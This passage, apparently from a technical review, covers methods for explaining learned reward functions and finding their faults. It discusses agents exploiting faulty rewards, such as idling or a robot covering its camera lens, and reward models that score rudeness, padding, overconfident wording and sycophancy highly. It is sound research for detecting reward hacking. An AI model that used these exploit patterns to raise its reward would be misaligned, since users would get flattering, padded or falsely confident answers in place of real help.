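Kalra and Brown say that they could detect the fault in Beam Rider before running reinforcement learning. This is believable, since tracing a decision requires only the tree and some recorded states. But they did not publish a prediction of the agents' behavior before training them. The 2023 version had already described the fault, next to a table in which one policy trained on the faulty tree scored 5,212. A reader who predicted from that tree that agents would avoid shooting would have been wrong about that policy but right about the agents in the final version. For CartPole, they knew where to look because they had anticipated the bias in the data.

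In the final version, the policy trained on the T-REX network failed in the same way as those trained on the tree. This counts in the tree's favour, because the fault was visible in its traces, whereas the network came with no such warning. However, Kalra and Brown did not apply saliency maps, edited inputs or any other local method to that network. Their experiment compares reading a tree with training a policy, so it does not show whether a local explanation of the network would have revealed the fault too.

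Two earlier experiments on Beam Rider bear on that question, though with different networks. The highest-scoring state that Brown and colleagues found for their network showed an enemy being destroyed, and the occlusion map was bright around the enemy ships and the shot. The lowest-scoring state showed the player's own ship being hit. For that network, nothing in the local explanation suggests that a flash was misinterpreted, and the policy also performed well, scoring 3,336 compared with 1,332 for the best demonstration.

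In the other experiment, researchers anticipated an exploit much like hiding, on a neural reward with no tree. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) used the same 12 ranked demonstrations as T-REX. It sampled 200,000 rewards consistent with the rankings, each a different weighting of 64 learned features, so each policy had a range of possible returns instead of just one. The researchers noticed that agents with higher true scores also tended to play longer games, and suspected that the learned reward might increase slightly with each step survived. To test this, they wrote a policy that never does anything.

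| Beam Rider policy | Average predicted return | Predicted return, 5th percentile | True score | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Never acts | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The idle policy had the highest average return although it never scored a point. This fault in the learned rewards concerned only the length of the game. The rewards correctly ranked four clips that people recorded, each exactly 1,000 steps long, with good play first and a player who sought out enemy bullets last. A test set of equal-length clips would not have revealed the fault.

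The 5th percentile did give a warning, because some of the sampled rewards penalised idleness heavily, but the warning was not very selective. In Breakout, a policy with a true score of 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, far below that of a policy that never released the ball. Neither policy resembled anything in the demonstrations, and adding one ranked game from each corrected both predictions.

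This forecast did not come true for trained agents either. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* trained a policy on the average of the sampled rewards, and it scored about 5,505 on Beam Rider, so it must have been shooting. Discounting may be the reason, because most of the benefit of surviving for 100,000 steps lies too far ahead to influence the agent. The idle policy earns about 0.001 per step and the partly trained agent about 0.019. If those rewards arrive evenly and the discount is 0.99, a common setting, the discounted return from the start of the game is about 0.1 for the idle policy and about 1.9 for the partly trained agent.

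Visible faults were often harmless in these experiments, at least under the conditions in which the agents trained. The CartPole tree ignored the cart's position, the Breakout tree counted missing bricks and the digit tree undervalued 1s, but none of these faults visibly damaged ordinary behaviour. Policies trained on the digit tree with unspecialised leaves did lose over a quarter of the possible return, and agents trained on the faulty Beam Rider tree played well in some runs and terribly in others. Poor agreement with the true reward doesn't always mean a low score either. Brown and colleagues' learned return for Q*bert tracked the true return badly, but their policy scored 32,346, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

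Rejecting every reward with a visible fault would therefore discard many that work. But an engineer who waited for bad behaviour would have missed the CartPole fault until a cart started near the edge. A tree is probably best used to decide which conditions to test. For CartPole that meant a different starting position, which took no new training, and for Breakout it would mean an agent good enough to clear the wall.

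Kalra and Brown propose applying the method to neural rewards already known to cause trouble, by distilling them into differentiable trees. The tree would then be only a surrogate for the neural reward and could leave out the fault the engineer hoped to find.

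## Alternative trajectories, and what a reader learns from them

Engineers can explain a neural reward without fitting a surrogate by showing people pairs of behaviours and the reward each one earns. Jan Wehner, Frans Oliehoek and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert generated such pairs automatically in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. In their introductory example, a car gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane. The 4 means little on its own, but the difference suggests that the reward penalises something about the swerve. A reader would need more pairs to tell whether the penalty is for swerving or for getting close to the other lane.

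### Changing the actions instead of the state

The hand-made edits in the maze experiments changed single transitions. Such an edit can create a situation that no sequence of actions leads to. In a simulated fire, for example, someone could erase a trapped person from the map although nobody had rescued them. The learned reward for that map would be of little use in predicting what an agent will do. Editing one state can also miss plans that take several steps to earn a reward.

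Wehner and colleagues instead start from a state that the agent really reached, choose different actions from there and let the simulator work out what follows. Every state in the alternative is therefore reachable. An explanation consists of the two short trajectories and their average rewards,

$$\bar r(t) = \frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{s \in t}\hat R(s),$$

where $|t|$ is the number of steps in trajectory $t$. Averaging lets a reader compare trajectories of different lengths.

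Restricting the pairs to reachable states rules out some informative tests. The mazes with no goal or several goals revealed the rule that Michaud and colleagues' network had learned, but an agent can't reach them by acting in the original maze. The restriction matters less for predicting exploitation, since an agent can only exploit states it can reach.

Pairs of short trajectories can also make harmless shaping look important. For example, the cleaning robot's shaped reward is $1-d+9.9\,b'-10\,b$. On a spotless floor, its average over three steps is 0.95 if the robot leaves the lens alone at $b=0.5$, and about $-0.67$ if it keeps the lens covered. A reader would wrongly conclude that the reward strongly discourages covering the lens.

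### Six criteria for a good pair

Most states offer many alternatives, so a search needs a way to rank them. Wehner and colleagues adapted six criteria for this from research on counterfactual explanations.

| Criterion | A pair scores well if | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The two rewards are far apart | Absolute difference between the average rewards |
| Proximity | The two behaviours are similar | Distance between the closest matching steps |
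| Diversity | It differs from earlier pairs | Differences in length, starting point and whether the alternative earned more or less |
| State importance | It starts where the choice of action matters | How strongly the policy favours some actions there |
| Realisticness | A trained policy might plausibly behave like the alternative | Average reward of the alternative minus that of the original |
| Sparsity | There is little to compare | Total number of steps |

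The program rescales each criterion to a range of 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. The criteria often conflict. For instance, longer and less similar alternatives tend to produce larger differences in reward, so improving validity often worsens proximity and sparsity.

State importance should be high where the policy's entropy is low, meaning that the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions. The paper's formula is the ordinary entropy, which would give these states the lowest importance, so the formula probably has a sign error.

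Wehner and colleagues measure realisticness by the reward an alternative earns rather than by its probability, which is unusual. They reason that a policy trained on a reward will tend towards behaviour that earns a lot of it. Together with validity, this criterion favours alternatives that earn much more than the policy's own behaviour, which is where an engineer should look for an exploit the policy has not found. However, they eventually gave realisticness the lowest of the six weights, 0.30, compared with 0.98 for validity.

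### Two ways to search

The simpler algorithm, Deviate and Continue, tries every state in a recorded run as a starting point. From each one, it draws an action from the policy and redraws until the action leads somewhere the original run did not go. It does this for three steps, then follows the policy with a 55 percent chance of stopping at each step. It cuts the original to the same length and scores the two as a pair, then keeps the best-scoring pair from the run.

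The other algorithm adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go-playing programs use to look ahead. It also tries every starting point, and from each one it builds a tree whose branches are actions and whose nodes are unfinished alternative trajectories. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The program selects a node that still has untried actions, balancing nodes that have scored well against nodes it has rarely visited.
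2. It adds one of the untried actions.
3. It completes the trajectory with random actions, with a 35 percent chance of stopping at each step, and scores the resulting pair.
4. It uses this score to update its estimates for the nodes that led there.

After ten rounds, the program commits to the action with the highest estimate and searches again from the next state, until it chooses to stop. To save time, it ignores any action the policy gives a probability of 0.3 percent or less.

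For comparison, a third program picked starting points and actions at random. The table shows averages over 1,000 explanations from each program, with different random weights for each explanation.

| | Monte Carlo search | Deviate and Continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Length in steps | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
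| Starting step, out of 75 | 21 | 20 | 43 |

### A burning building

The experiments used a six-by-six grid representing a burning building. The agent, seven trapped people and some obstacles start in random places, and a fire extinguisher sits in one corner. The agent rescues a person by standing next to them and interacting with their square, and uses the extinguisher by standing on it. The true reward is 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher.

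Wehner and colleagues trained an expert on this reward and recorded 1,000 of its runs. They then used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to train a reward network and a new policy against each other. The reward network learned to distinguish the expert's runs from the policy's, while the policy learned to produce runs that the reward network would classify as the expert's. Once they had the learned reward and the trained policy, they recorded 1,000 of the policy's runs and used each algorithm to generate one explanation per run.

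*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, reports some faults that were visible in the pairs. In some situations, the learned reward for using the extinguisher was not positive. The learned reward was also often higher when the agent stood on a trapped person's square, even when this had no apparent benefit. This looks like a possible exploit, because the agent has to step off the square before it can rescue the person, and by staying there it could collect learned reward without earning any true reward. Wehner presents these observations as anecdotal and does not say whether the policy behaved this way.

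### A network in place of a reader

To measure how much the explanations convey, Wehner and colleagues trained another network to stand in for a human reader. It received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the nearest person. From 800 explanations, it learned to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference between the two. For the second task, training minimised

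$$\Bigl[\bigl(M(t_{\text{org}})-M(t_{\text{cf}})\bigr)-\bigl(\bar r(t_{\text{org}})-\bar r(t_{\text{cf}})\bigr)\Bigr]^2,$$

where $M$ is the reader's prediction, $t_{\text{org}}$ the original trajectory and $t_{\text{cf}}$ the alternative.

This tests whether many local explanations add up to global knowledge. The reader is in effect a surrogate fitted to the explained trajectories, and the correlation between its predictions and the learned reward measures its fidelity. When readers were tested on new explanations from the same algorithm that produced their training explanations, the correlation was at least 0.95 for all three algorithms. They did much worse on a mixed test of 600 explanations, 200 from each algorithm.

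| Source of the reader's 800 explanations | Correlation for average reward | Correlation for difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo search | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Deviate and Continue | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about 36 percent of the variation in reward. Performance on unfamiliar trajectories may be worse than the table shows, because the algorithm the reader had learned from also produced a third of the mixed test.

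Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low correlations, including too few examples, information lost in the 46 features, gaps in coverage, and noise in the learned reward, which often differed between apparently similar situations. Gaps in coverage seem the most likely, because readers achieved correlations of at least 0.95 with the same features and the same noisy reward when the explanations were of a kind they had already seen.

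The experiment had no reader that learned from single trajectories, so it doesn't show that a reader learns more from pairs than from the same number of separate examples. The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the reader. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model, it learned best from Deviate and Continue, and the correlations were lower, at 0.1 to 0.4.

To find out which criteria mattered, Wehner and colleagues generated explanations with 30 random sets of weights and compared how well the resulting readers did. Higher weights on validity had the strongest correlation with better performance. The correlations were moderate for realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance, and near zero or slightly negative for sparsity. But with only 30 sets, a rank correlation below about 0.36 could easily be due to chance. The best set gave sparsity a high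 weight of 0.85, which they think may be a fluke. Short trajectories probably matter more to people, who can keep track of only a few differences at once.

### Exploits that the policy has not found

The trained policy supplies the original runs and guides both searches. Wehner points out that this keeps the explanations close to what the policy already does. It also means engineers must train a policy before they can explain the reward, which is a problem if a badly trained policy could do harm.

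The cleaning robot shows how an exploit could go unnoticed. Suppose its policy has not discovered the bonus for a covered lens and has only a 0.1 percent chance of covering the lens at each step. The Monte Carlo search would never show a covered lens, because it excludes actions that unlikely. Deviate and Continue would try at least three actions from each starting point, or 225 per 75-step run, giving it about a 20 percent chance of covering the lens in each run. Over 1,000 runs, it would almost certainly cover the lens many times, and the large difference in reward would make those pairs more likely to be selected. If the probability at each step were one in a million, however, the chance of covering the lens even once in 1,000 runs would be only about 20 percent.

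Engineers looking for exploits could probably lower the Monte Carlo search's cut-off. Wehner and colleagues tested cut-offs from 0.1 to 10 percent and found no significant difference in explanation quality. But these explanations average under three steps, so they would still tend to miss an exploit that takes a long time to set up.

The criteria narrow the coverage further. Both searches tended to start early in a run, probably because rewards varied more while many people still needed rescuing. The explanations would therefore rarely show a fault that appeared only after the last rescue. The diversity criterion is meant to prevent such gaps, but it had little influence on the choice. On average, the pair that Deviate and Continue chose ranked above 80 percent of the candidates for validity but only 37 percent for diversity.

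### What people learn from reward explanations

Wehner and colleagues did not test the pairs on people. Reading all 800 explanations at one minute each would take more than 13 hours, so people would have to learn from far fewer. Other researchers have tested how well people understand rewards, but with different kinds of explanation.

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) planned to compare six kinds of explanation for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Three describe the features: the full list of weights, a subset of the weights, or abstractions that combine several features into one concept. The other three show behaviour: the best and worst trajectories, a selection of important moments, or a breakdown of the reward an action is expected to bring. The full list of weights is a global explanation, while those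 based on behaviour are mostly collections of local examples.

Four proposed tests measure how well a person understands a robot's reward function. Participants describe the reward in their own words, select and weight the relevant features from a list, choose the trajectory the robot would prefer, and demonstrate the best behaviour under the robot's reward. For the first two tests, the score is the number of features and weight comparisons that the participant's account shares with the correct one, divided by the number of distinct features and comparisons across the two accounts. Suppose the reward depends on features A and B, with more weight on A, and a participant names A and C, also with more weight on A. The accounts share only A. Together they contain three features (A, B and C) and two comparisons (A over B and A over C), so the score is 1/5.

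The score for the last test is

$$BD = 1-\frac{R(\xi^*)-R(\xi_H)}{R(\xi^*)} = \frac{R(\xi_H)}{R(\xi^*)},$$

where $\xi^*$ is the best trajectory under the robot's reward, $\xi_H$ is the person's demonstration and $R$ is the robot's reward for each.

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah's results favoured feature descriptions more broadly than they had expected. They had predicted that feature descriptions would work better in simple settings and demonstrations of behaviour would work better in complex ones. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found it more work. Direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all of it was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions helped understanding more than anything except direct information,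 and they were associated with a lower workload when the reward was complex.

These results are encouraging for global explanations, but a neural reward has no list of weights to show, and a surrogate's list could be wrong. Abstractions also take work to create. Those in this study were made by hand, and *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023) describes generating them automatically as an open problem.

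None of the four planned tests required anyone to predict exploitation, although the last, which asks people to demonstrate the best behaviour, comes close. If researchers explained the cleaning robot's faulty reward, someone who missed the bonus for a covered lens would clean the floor and score at most a third. By explaining a reward with a known fault, researchers could use this test to study whether people can predict exploitation.

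### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to choose what to attack. The rules of the game fixed the reward, so the explanations were about the agent's forecasts of future reward, not a learned reward function.

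The agent made a separate forecast for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones. Its overall forecast for an action $a$ in state $s$ was the sum

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a),$$

where $c$ is a type of reward. One group of participants saw these forecasts as bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanation. Anderson and colleagues made the maps by changing whole objects, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much each forecast changed.

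At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw the actual choice and any explanation of it. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Like the stand-in reader, they had to build a general account from a series of local explanations.

Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none ($p=0.005$). When Anderson and colleagues combined groups, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who did not ($p=0.012$). The evidence for the same effect with saliency maps was weaker ($p=0.086$). How well participants predicted the agent's next move varied widely between situations, and there was no evidence that any group improved over the session.

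The agent in the study also had something like a hidden fault. It often forecast heavy penalties for damage to friendly forts even when it was evaluating an attack on an enemy. Its play did not reveal the fault, because it appeared never to attack a friendly fort unless it had no other option. Eight participants pointed out the faulty forecasts, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Roughly half of the participants saw the bars, so if the bars had made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that group was about 1 in 250. The local explanation therefore helped people find a fault they had not been told to look for, but about seven in eight of those who saw the bars did not mention it.

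### Contrasts and reading errors

Wehner and colleagues chose pairs partly because people often learn by contrast, but contrast does not always make an explanation easier to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) gave people decision trees that described how an agent moved through a maze. Some trees showed every action, while others showed only where the agent differed from a simple policy that participants had memorised. The contrastive trees were never significantly better, even when they were much smaller, and people were slower with them when both trees were large. Pairs of trajectories may be easier to use because they show both behaviours, whereas these participants had to keep the memorised policy in mind.

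The same study shows how often people misread an accurate explanation. The trees matched the agent's policy in at least 99 percent of states. The researchers had excluded 36 of the 87 recruits for failing practice questions, but even with a complete tree in front of them, the remaining participants predicted the wrong action 10 to 17 percent of the time, depending on the sizes of the trees. At that rate, misreadings would cause far more wrong predictions than the trees' inaccuracies.

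None of these participants had to predict how an agent would exploit a reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study with a related aim. It tests whether explaining which features a robot arm has not learned properly helps people correct it more than watching it move does. The researchers train a new reward on each person's demonstrations and measure the true reward of the trajectories it selects. This measures how well people can repair a reward, which may not require them to foresee what an agent would do with the faulty one.

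Wehner suggests studying alternative trajectories by asking people to find a flaw that researchers have deliberately put into the reward. One group would see pairs of trajectories and another would see twice as many single trajectories, so that both saw the same amount of behaviour. Researchers could also ask each group to predict what an agent trained on the flawed reward would do, then train such an agent to check their predictions.

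## Language reward models explained by rewriting responses

In text, a rewritten response plays the role of an alternative trajectory. A reward model's score for a response is meaningful only relative to its scores for other responses to the same prompt, so *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) aims to explain why a model scored one response above another by finding changes to either response that would reverse the order.

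### Fifteen rewrites of each response

Suppose the reward model scores response $y_+$ above response $y_-$ for a prompt $x$. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, make $y_+$ worse or $y_-$ better in one named respect, such as clarity. The rewrite is a counterfactual if it reverses the order, which means

$$\hat R(x,y'_+) < \hat R(x,y_-) \quad\text{or}\quad \hat R(x,y'_-) > \hat R(x,y_+).$$

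If the order stays the same, the rewrite is a semifactual, and the attribute presumably mattered less to that comparison.

The study used 15 attributes: appropriateness, assertiveness, avoidance of the question, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (whether the response touches on private information) and verbosity. Most came from asking GPT-4o what might have caused each preference and then grouping its answers.

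GPT-4o first identified the words relevant to an attribute, then focused its changes on them. With this restriction, 74 percent of comparisons on one dataset had at least one semifactual for each response. Without it, only 13 percent did, because GPT-4o rewrote so much that nearly every rewrite reversed the order. The number of reversals therefore depends on how heavily the rewriter edits as well as on what the reward model responds to.

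The experiments covered three small reward models. Two of them, v1 and v2 below, had the same design and 0.4 billion parameters but different training data. The third, Pythia, had 1.4 billion parameters. The comparisons came from HelpSteer2, a set of long chatbot answers, and from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between shorter answers. The table shows how often at least one of the 15 rewrites reversed the order of the two answers, for 150 comparisons from each dataset.

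| Dataset | By worsening the preferred response | By improving the other | Both | Both, best alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmless | 76% | 85% | 69% | 26% |
| HH-RLHF helpful | 81% | 98% | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 | 83% | 39% | 33% | 4% |

The alternative methods unsurprisingly rarely turned a losing response into a winner, since their changes were undirected. The low figure for HelpSteer2 probably has to do with how Jiang and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept only those where people had rated one response higher in all five respects, so improving the other response in one respect would seldom make up the difference.

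In one comparison about betting on dog fights, the v2 model correctly scored a reply that avoided the question higher than the other reply. Rewriting the higher-scoring reply to discuss dog fights lowered its score, as it should, but adding disrespectful language raised it. Adding details about how to spot a winning dog raised the other reply's score.

To follow up on the disrespectful language, Jiang and colleagues compared 110 evasive replies, many of them similar to "What do you mean?", with versions that had "the hell" inserted. Pythia scored the rude version higher 75 percent of the time, v2 56 percent and v1 51 percent. Two much stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so 30 and 15 percent of the time. As with the saliency maps of the maze, a local explanation suggested a rule, and further edits tested it. Nobody had listed rudeness to users as a suspected fault of these models,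 but the list of attributes included "appropriateness", which led to the finding.

### Adding up the reversals

To describe a whole reward model, Jiang and colleagues calculated a preference flip rate for each attribute, which is the share of comparisons that reverse when a response is rewritten to change that attribute. They drew 500 comparisons from each dataset and kept those where all three reward models agreed.

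On the harmless data, v2, the only one of the three models trained on that dataset, was most sensitive to harmlessness, avoidance of the question, sensitivity and neutrality. When Jiang and colleagues worsened the preferred responses, v2's ranking of the 15 attributes had a Kendall's $\tau$ (another rank correlation) of only 0.16 with v1's and 0.10 with Pythia's, while v1's and Pythia's rankings had a $\tau$ of 0.68. Because the difference in training was known, this is decent evidence that flip rates reflect real differences between the models.

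A reward model's ranking of attributes depends on how the responses are rewritten, even on one dataset. Rankings from worsening the preferred responses and rankings from improving the others had correlations between 0.03 and 0.49, so Jiang and colleagues report the two separately.

Flip rates also depend on how close the original comparisons were. Suppose a friendly tone adds exactly 1 to the reward of any response. Making the losing response friendlier then reverses every comparison with a reward gap below 1 and no others. The flip rate would be 50 percent in a dataset where half the gaps are that small and 10 percent in one where a tenth are, although tone has the same effect on reward in both. Ranking attributes by flip rate within one dataset is therefore safer than comparing flip rates across datasets.

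Keeping only the comparisons on which all the models agreed makes it fairer to compare the models, but it also discards the cases where one model made a mistake and the others didn't. Those cases might have been the most useful to explain.

### What a rewrite changes by accident

A language model told to change one attribute of a response usually changes others too. GPT-4o corrects typos almost every time it rewrites something, whatever the instruction. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to remove such side effects from an average.

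Let $W$ be 1 if a response has some attribute and 0 if it does not. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat R(x,y(1)) - \hat R(x,y(0))\bigr],$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are the same response with and without the attribute. The naive estimate is the average reward of responses that have the attribute minus the average of those that lack it. This mixes in everything that goes with the attribute in the data. If negative film reviews contain more typos, an apparent effect of sentiment may be an effect of typos. The naive estimate also compares responses to different prompts, so harmless shifts in the scores for each prompt no longer cancel.

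Comparing each response with its own rewrite solves these problems but adds the rewriter's side effects. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice and ignore the original. If a response has the attribute, they remove it and then put it back, and compare the two rewrites:

$$\delta = \hat R\bigl(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr) - \hat R\bigl(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\bigr),$$

where $\text{Re}(y,w)$ is the rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. If the response lacks the attribute, they add it, remove it again and subtract the second reward from the first. The estimate is the average of $\delta$ over all responses.

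One test of double rewriting measured the effect of whether a film review starts with a vowel, which no sensible reward model would care about. In one version, typos were added to 30 percent of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored $-7.6$ on a reward model called FsfairX. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to $-5.6$. Rewriting that version to start with a vowel again left the score at $-5.6$. A single rewrite would suggest that the vowel changes the reward by $-7.6-(-5.6)=-2.0$, whereas the double rewrite gives $-5.6-(-5.6)=0$. Across all the reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

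The proof that this works in general is short. It assumes that the reward is a sum $f(W,Z)+g(\xi)$, where $Z$ covers whatever the rewriter leaves alone and $\xi$ whatever it changes by accident. It also assumes that the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions. Writing $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ for those of the first and second rewrites,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = f(1,Z) - f(0,Z) + \mathbb{E}\,g(\xi_2) - \mathbb{E}\,g(\xi_1) = f(1,Z)-f(0,Z).$$

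This second assumption seems doubtful for an attribute like length. A rewriter tends to add information when asked for a longer answer and cut it when asked for a shorter one, so these side effects would not cancel. One could reply that the added information is part of what "longer" means. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly defines the attribute, and they recommend adjusting the instruction until the rewrites look right.

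Some of the rewrites are strange. One original response said it did not understand the term "task rabbit" and asked for clarification. When told to make this more positive, GPT-4o instead explained what Task Rabbit is, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite, a less positive explanation, scored 0.094. Using a single rewrite, the estimated effect of positive sentiment would be 0.031, more than twice the 0.014 from the double rewrite, because it would include the benefit of answering the question.

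The correction changes conclusions about reward models in use. The naive estimates were much larger than the corrected ones for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also evaluated a reward model designed by other researchers to fix several biases of FsfairX, including its length bias. By the corrected estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it had first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

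The effect of removing an attribute from responses that have it can also differ substantially from the effect of adding it to responses that don't, much as Jiang and colleagues found with flips. The average treatment effect averages the two, weighted by how common the attribute is in the data.

### A model trained to name what raises the reward

Both methods require someone to choose the attributes first. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that strong reward models were biased towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular order, neither of which is among the 15 attributes.

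He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead trained a language model to suggest the behaviours. For 4,825 pairs of scored responses, they had GPT-4o write down why one response might have scored higher than the other. They then trained open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to imitate these explanations. The resulting explainer then proposed several behaviours for each of 4,000 further pairs.

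He and colleagues next tested each proposal by having another language model add the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A proposal passed if adding the behaviour raised the reward and removing it lowered the reward. They then trained the explainer further with direct preference optimisation, which makes better outputs (here, the proposals that passed) more likely relative to worse ones.

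In one example, the reward model RM-Mistral scored two answers to the equation $2v-24+26=0$, whose solution is $v=-1$. It gave 4.8 to a worked solution that arrived at 24, and 2.4 to a bare answer of 4. The explainer generated the hypothesis that the step-by-step working had earned the higher score. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its reward to 1.2, and adding steps to the second raised its reward to 3.7. Jiang and colleagues call the removal a counterfactual and the addition a semifactual. Both answers were wrong, so RM-Mistral was evidently rewarding the appearance of working.

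Testing in both directions also gives some protection against the side effects that worried Reber and colleagues. Suppose a behaviour itself changes the reward by $a$, and the side effects of a rewrite add $c$ whether the rewrite adds or removes the behaviour. Adding the behaviour then changes the reward by $a+c$, and removing it changes the reward by $c-a$. The proposal passes only if $a>|c|$, so a side effect such as corrected typos cannot make an irrelevant behaviour pass. A side effect still can if it raises the reward when the behaviour is added and lowers it when the behaviour is removed. One proposal was that the reward model gave higher rewards to responses that invited the user to say which kind of wave they meant. To remove the invitation, the rewriter deleted the response's last paragraph. The reward fell by 0.3, which could be due to the missing invitation or to the shorter response.

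The table shows the share of proposals that passed in both directions on 300 new pairs, with three proposals for each. The RewardExplainer column gives the best of three versions.

| Reward model | RewardExplainer | GPT-4o | Attributes from Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 48.4% | 35.6% | 21.1% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7 billion) | 41.4% | 35.0% | 23.1% |
| RM-Mistral | 45.3% | 38.1% | 19.2% |

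The explainer's success seems to come from its training on test results. Before that training, it passed only 32.3 percent of the time on FsfairX, slightly less often than GPT-4o, its teacher model.

The comparison with Jiang and colleagues is less fair than it looks. GPT-4o picked three of their attributes for each pair, and a broad word like "clarity" poorly describes how two particular responses differ. Their method was also designed to count reversals, whereas RewardExplainer was trained on nearly the same test used to evaluate it. The test is lenient too, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If rewrites moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter of proposals would pass.

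More than half of RewardExplainer's proposals still failed the test. Yet when a language model had to guess the higher-scoring response from a proposal alone, it was right 91.6 percent of the time for FsfairX. So most proposals correctly described a difference between the responses, but a reader could not tell from the text of the explanations alone which ones had passed the test.

### Six suspected patterns

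He and colleagues then looked for faults using 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral. They kept a proposal only if it passed in both directions and the reward model had disagreed with human judges about that pair. GPT-5.5 merged the remaining proposals into six patterns that a policy might exploit.

| Pattern | What the response does |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Says the same thing again at greater length |
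| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal or technical wording for the same content |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats details from the user's own message |
| Scope broadening | Adds related topics that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Uses firmer wording than the evidence supports |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds precise-looking ranges or confidence levels |

They used the same procedure on FsfairX and Skywork-V2, then tried to remove the faults by retraining. For each pattern, GPT-4o rewrote responses that people had rejected to show the pattern, and the reward model learned to keep scoring them below the responses people had chosen. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. As a control, they retrained each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

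Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench, the main test in *HARVE*, from 1,203 pairs of responses. Each pair has a good response and a "hacked" one with a planted flaw. The 13 kinds of flaw fall into five groups: fake authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, answering a different question, and style over substance. For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini planted the flaws, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 came from an existing benchmark. The score is the share of pairs in which the good response gets the higher reward, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Eight reward models scored between 67.5 and 84.1 percent on the 967 pairs reserved for testing.

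| Reward model | Before retraining | Ordinary data only | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

FsfairX gained 7.6 points, but ordinary data alone produced 4.6 of them, so only about 3 points can be attributed to the explanations. On JudgeBiasBench, another test of reward model biases, the targeted data contributed more, 5.3 points of a 7.8-point gain.

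The link to the six patterns looks weaker when the results are split by type of flaw. Most of the patterns concern style, but on the style-over-substance group RM-Mistral scored 75.1 percent with targeted data and 75.7 percent with ordinary data. Targeted data did not beat ordinary data on that group in any of the three reward models. RM-Mistral improved most on responses that answered a different question, from 47.4 to 74.3 percent. These make up less than a quarter of the test pairs but account for about three quarters of its total gain, and ordinary data also produced most of that improvement. Of the six patterns, only scope broadening is related to this flaw, and only loosely.

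The benchmark is also a poor test of verbosity padding, because Liu and colleagues kept the hacked legal answers about the same length as the good ones, with an average ratio of 1.01, so that the hacked answers could not be identified by length.

### What one list leaves out

He and colleagues also made a general list of what RM-Mistral rewards. They collected the explainer's proposals for 100 pairs and grouped those with similar meanings. Language models then summarised each group, merged the summaries and dropped whatever was specific to a task or subject, which left 15 statements.

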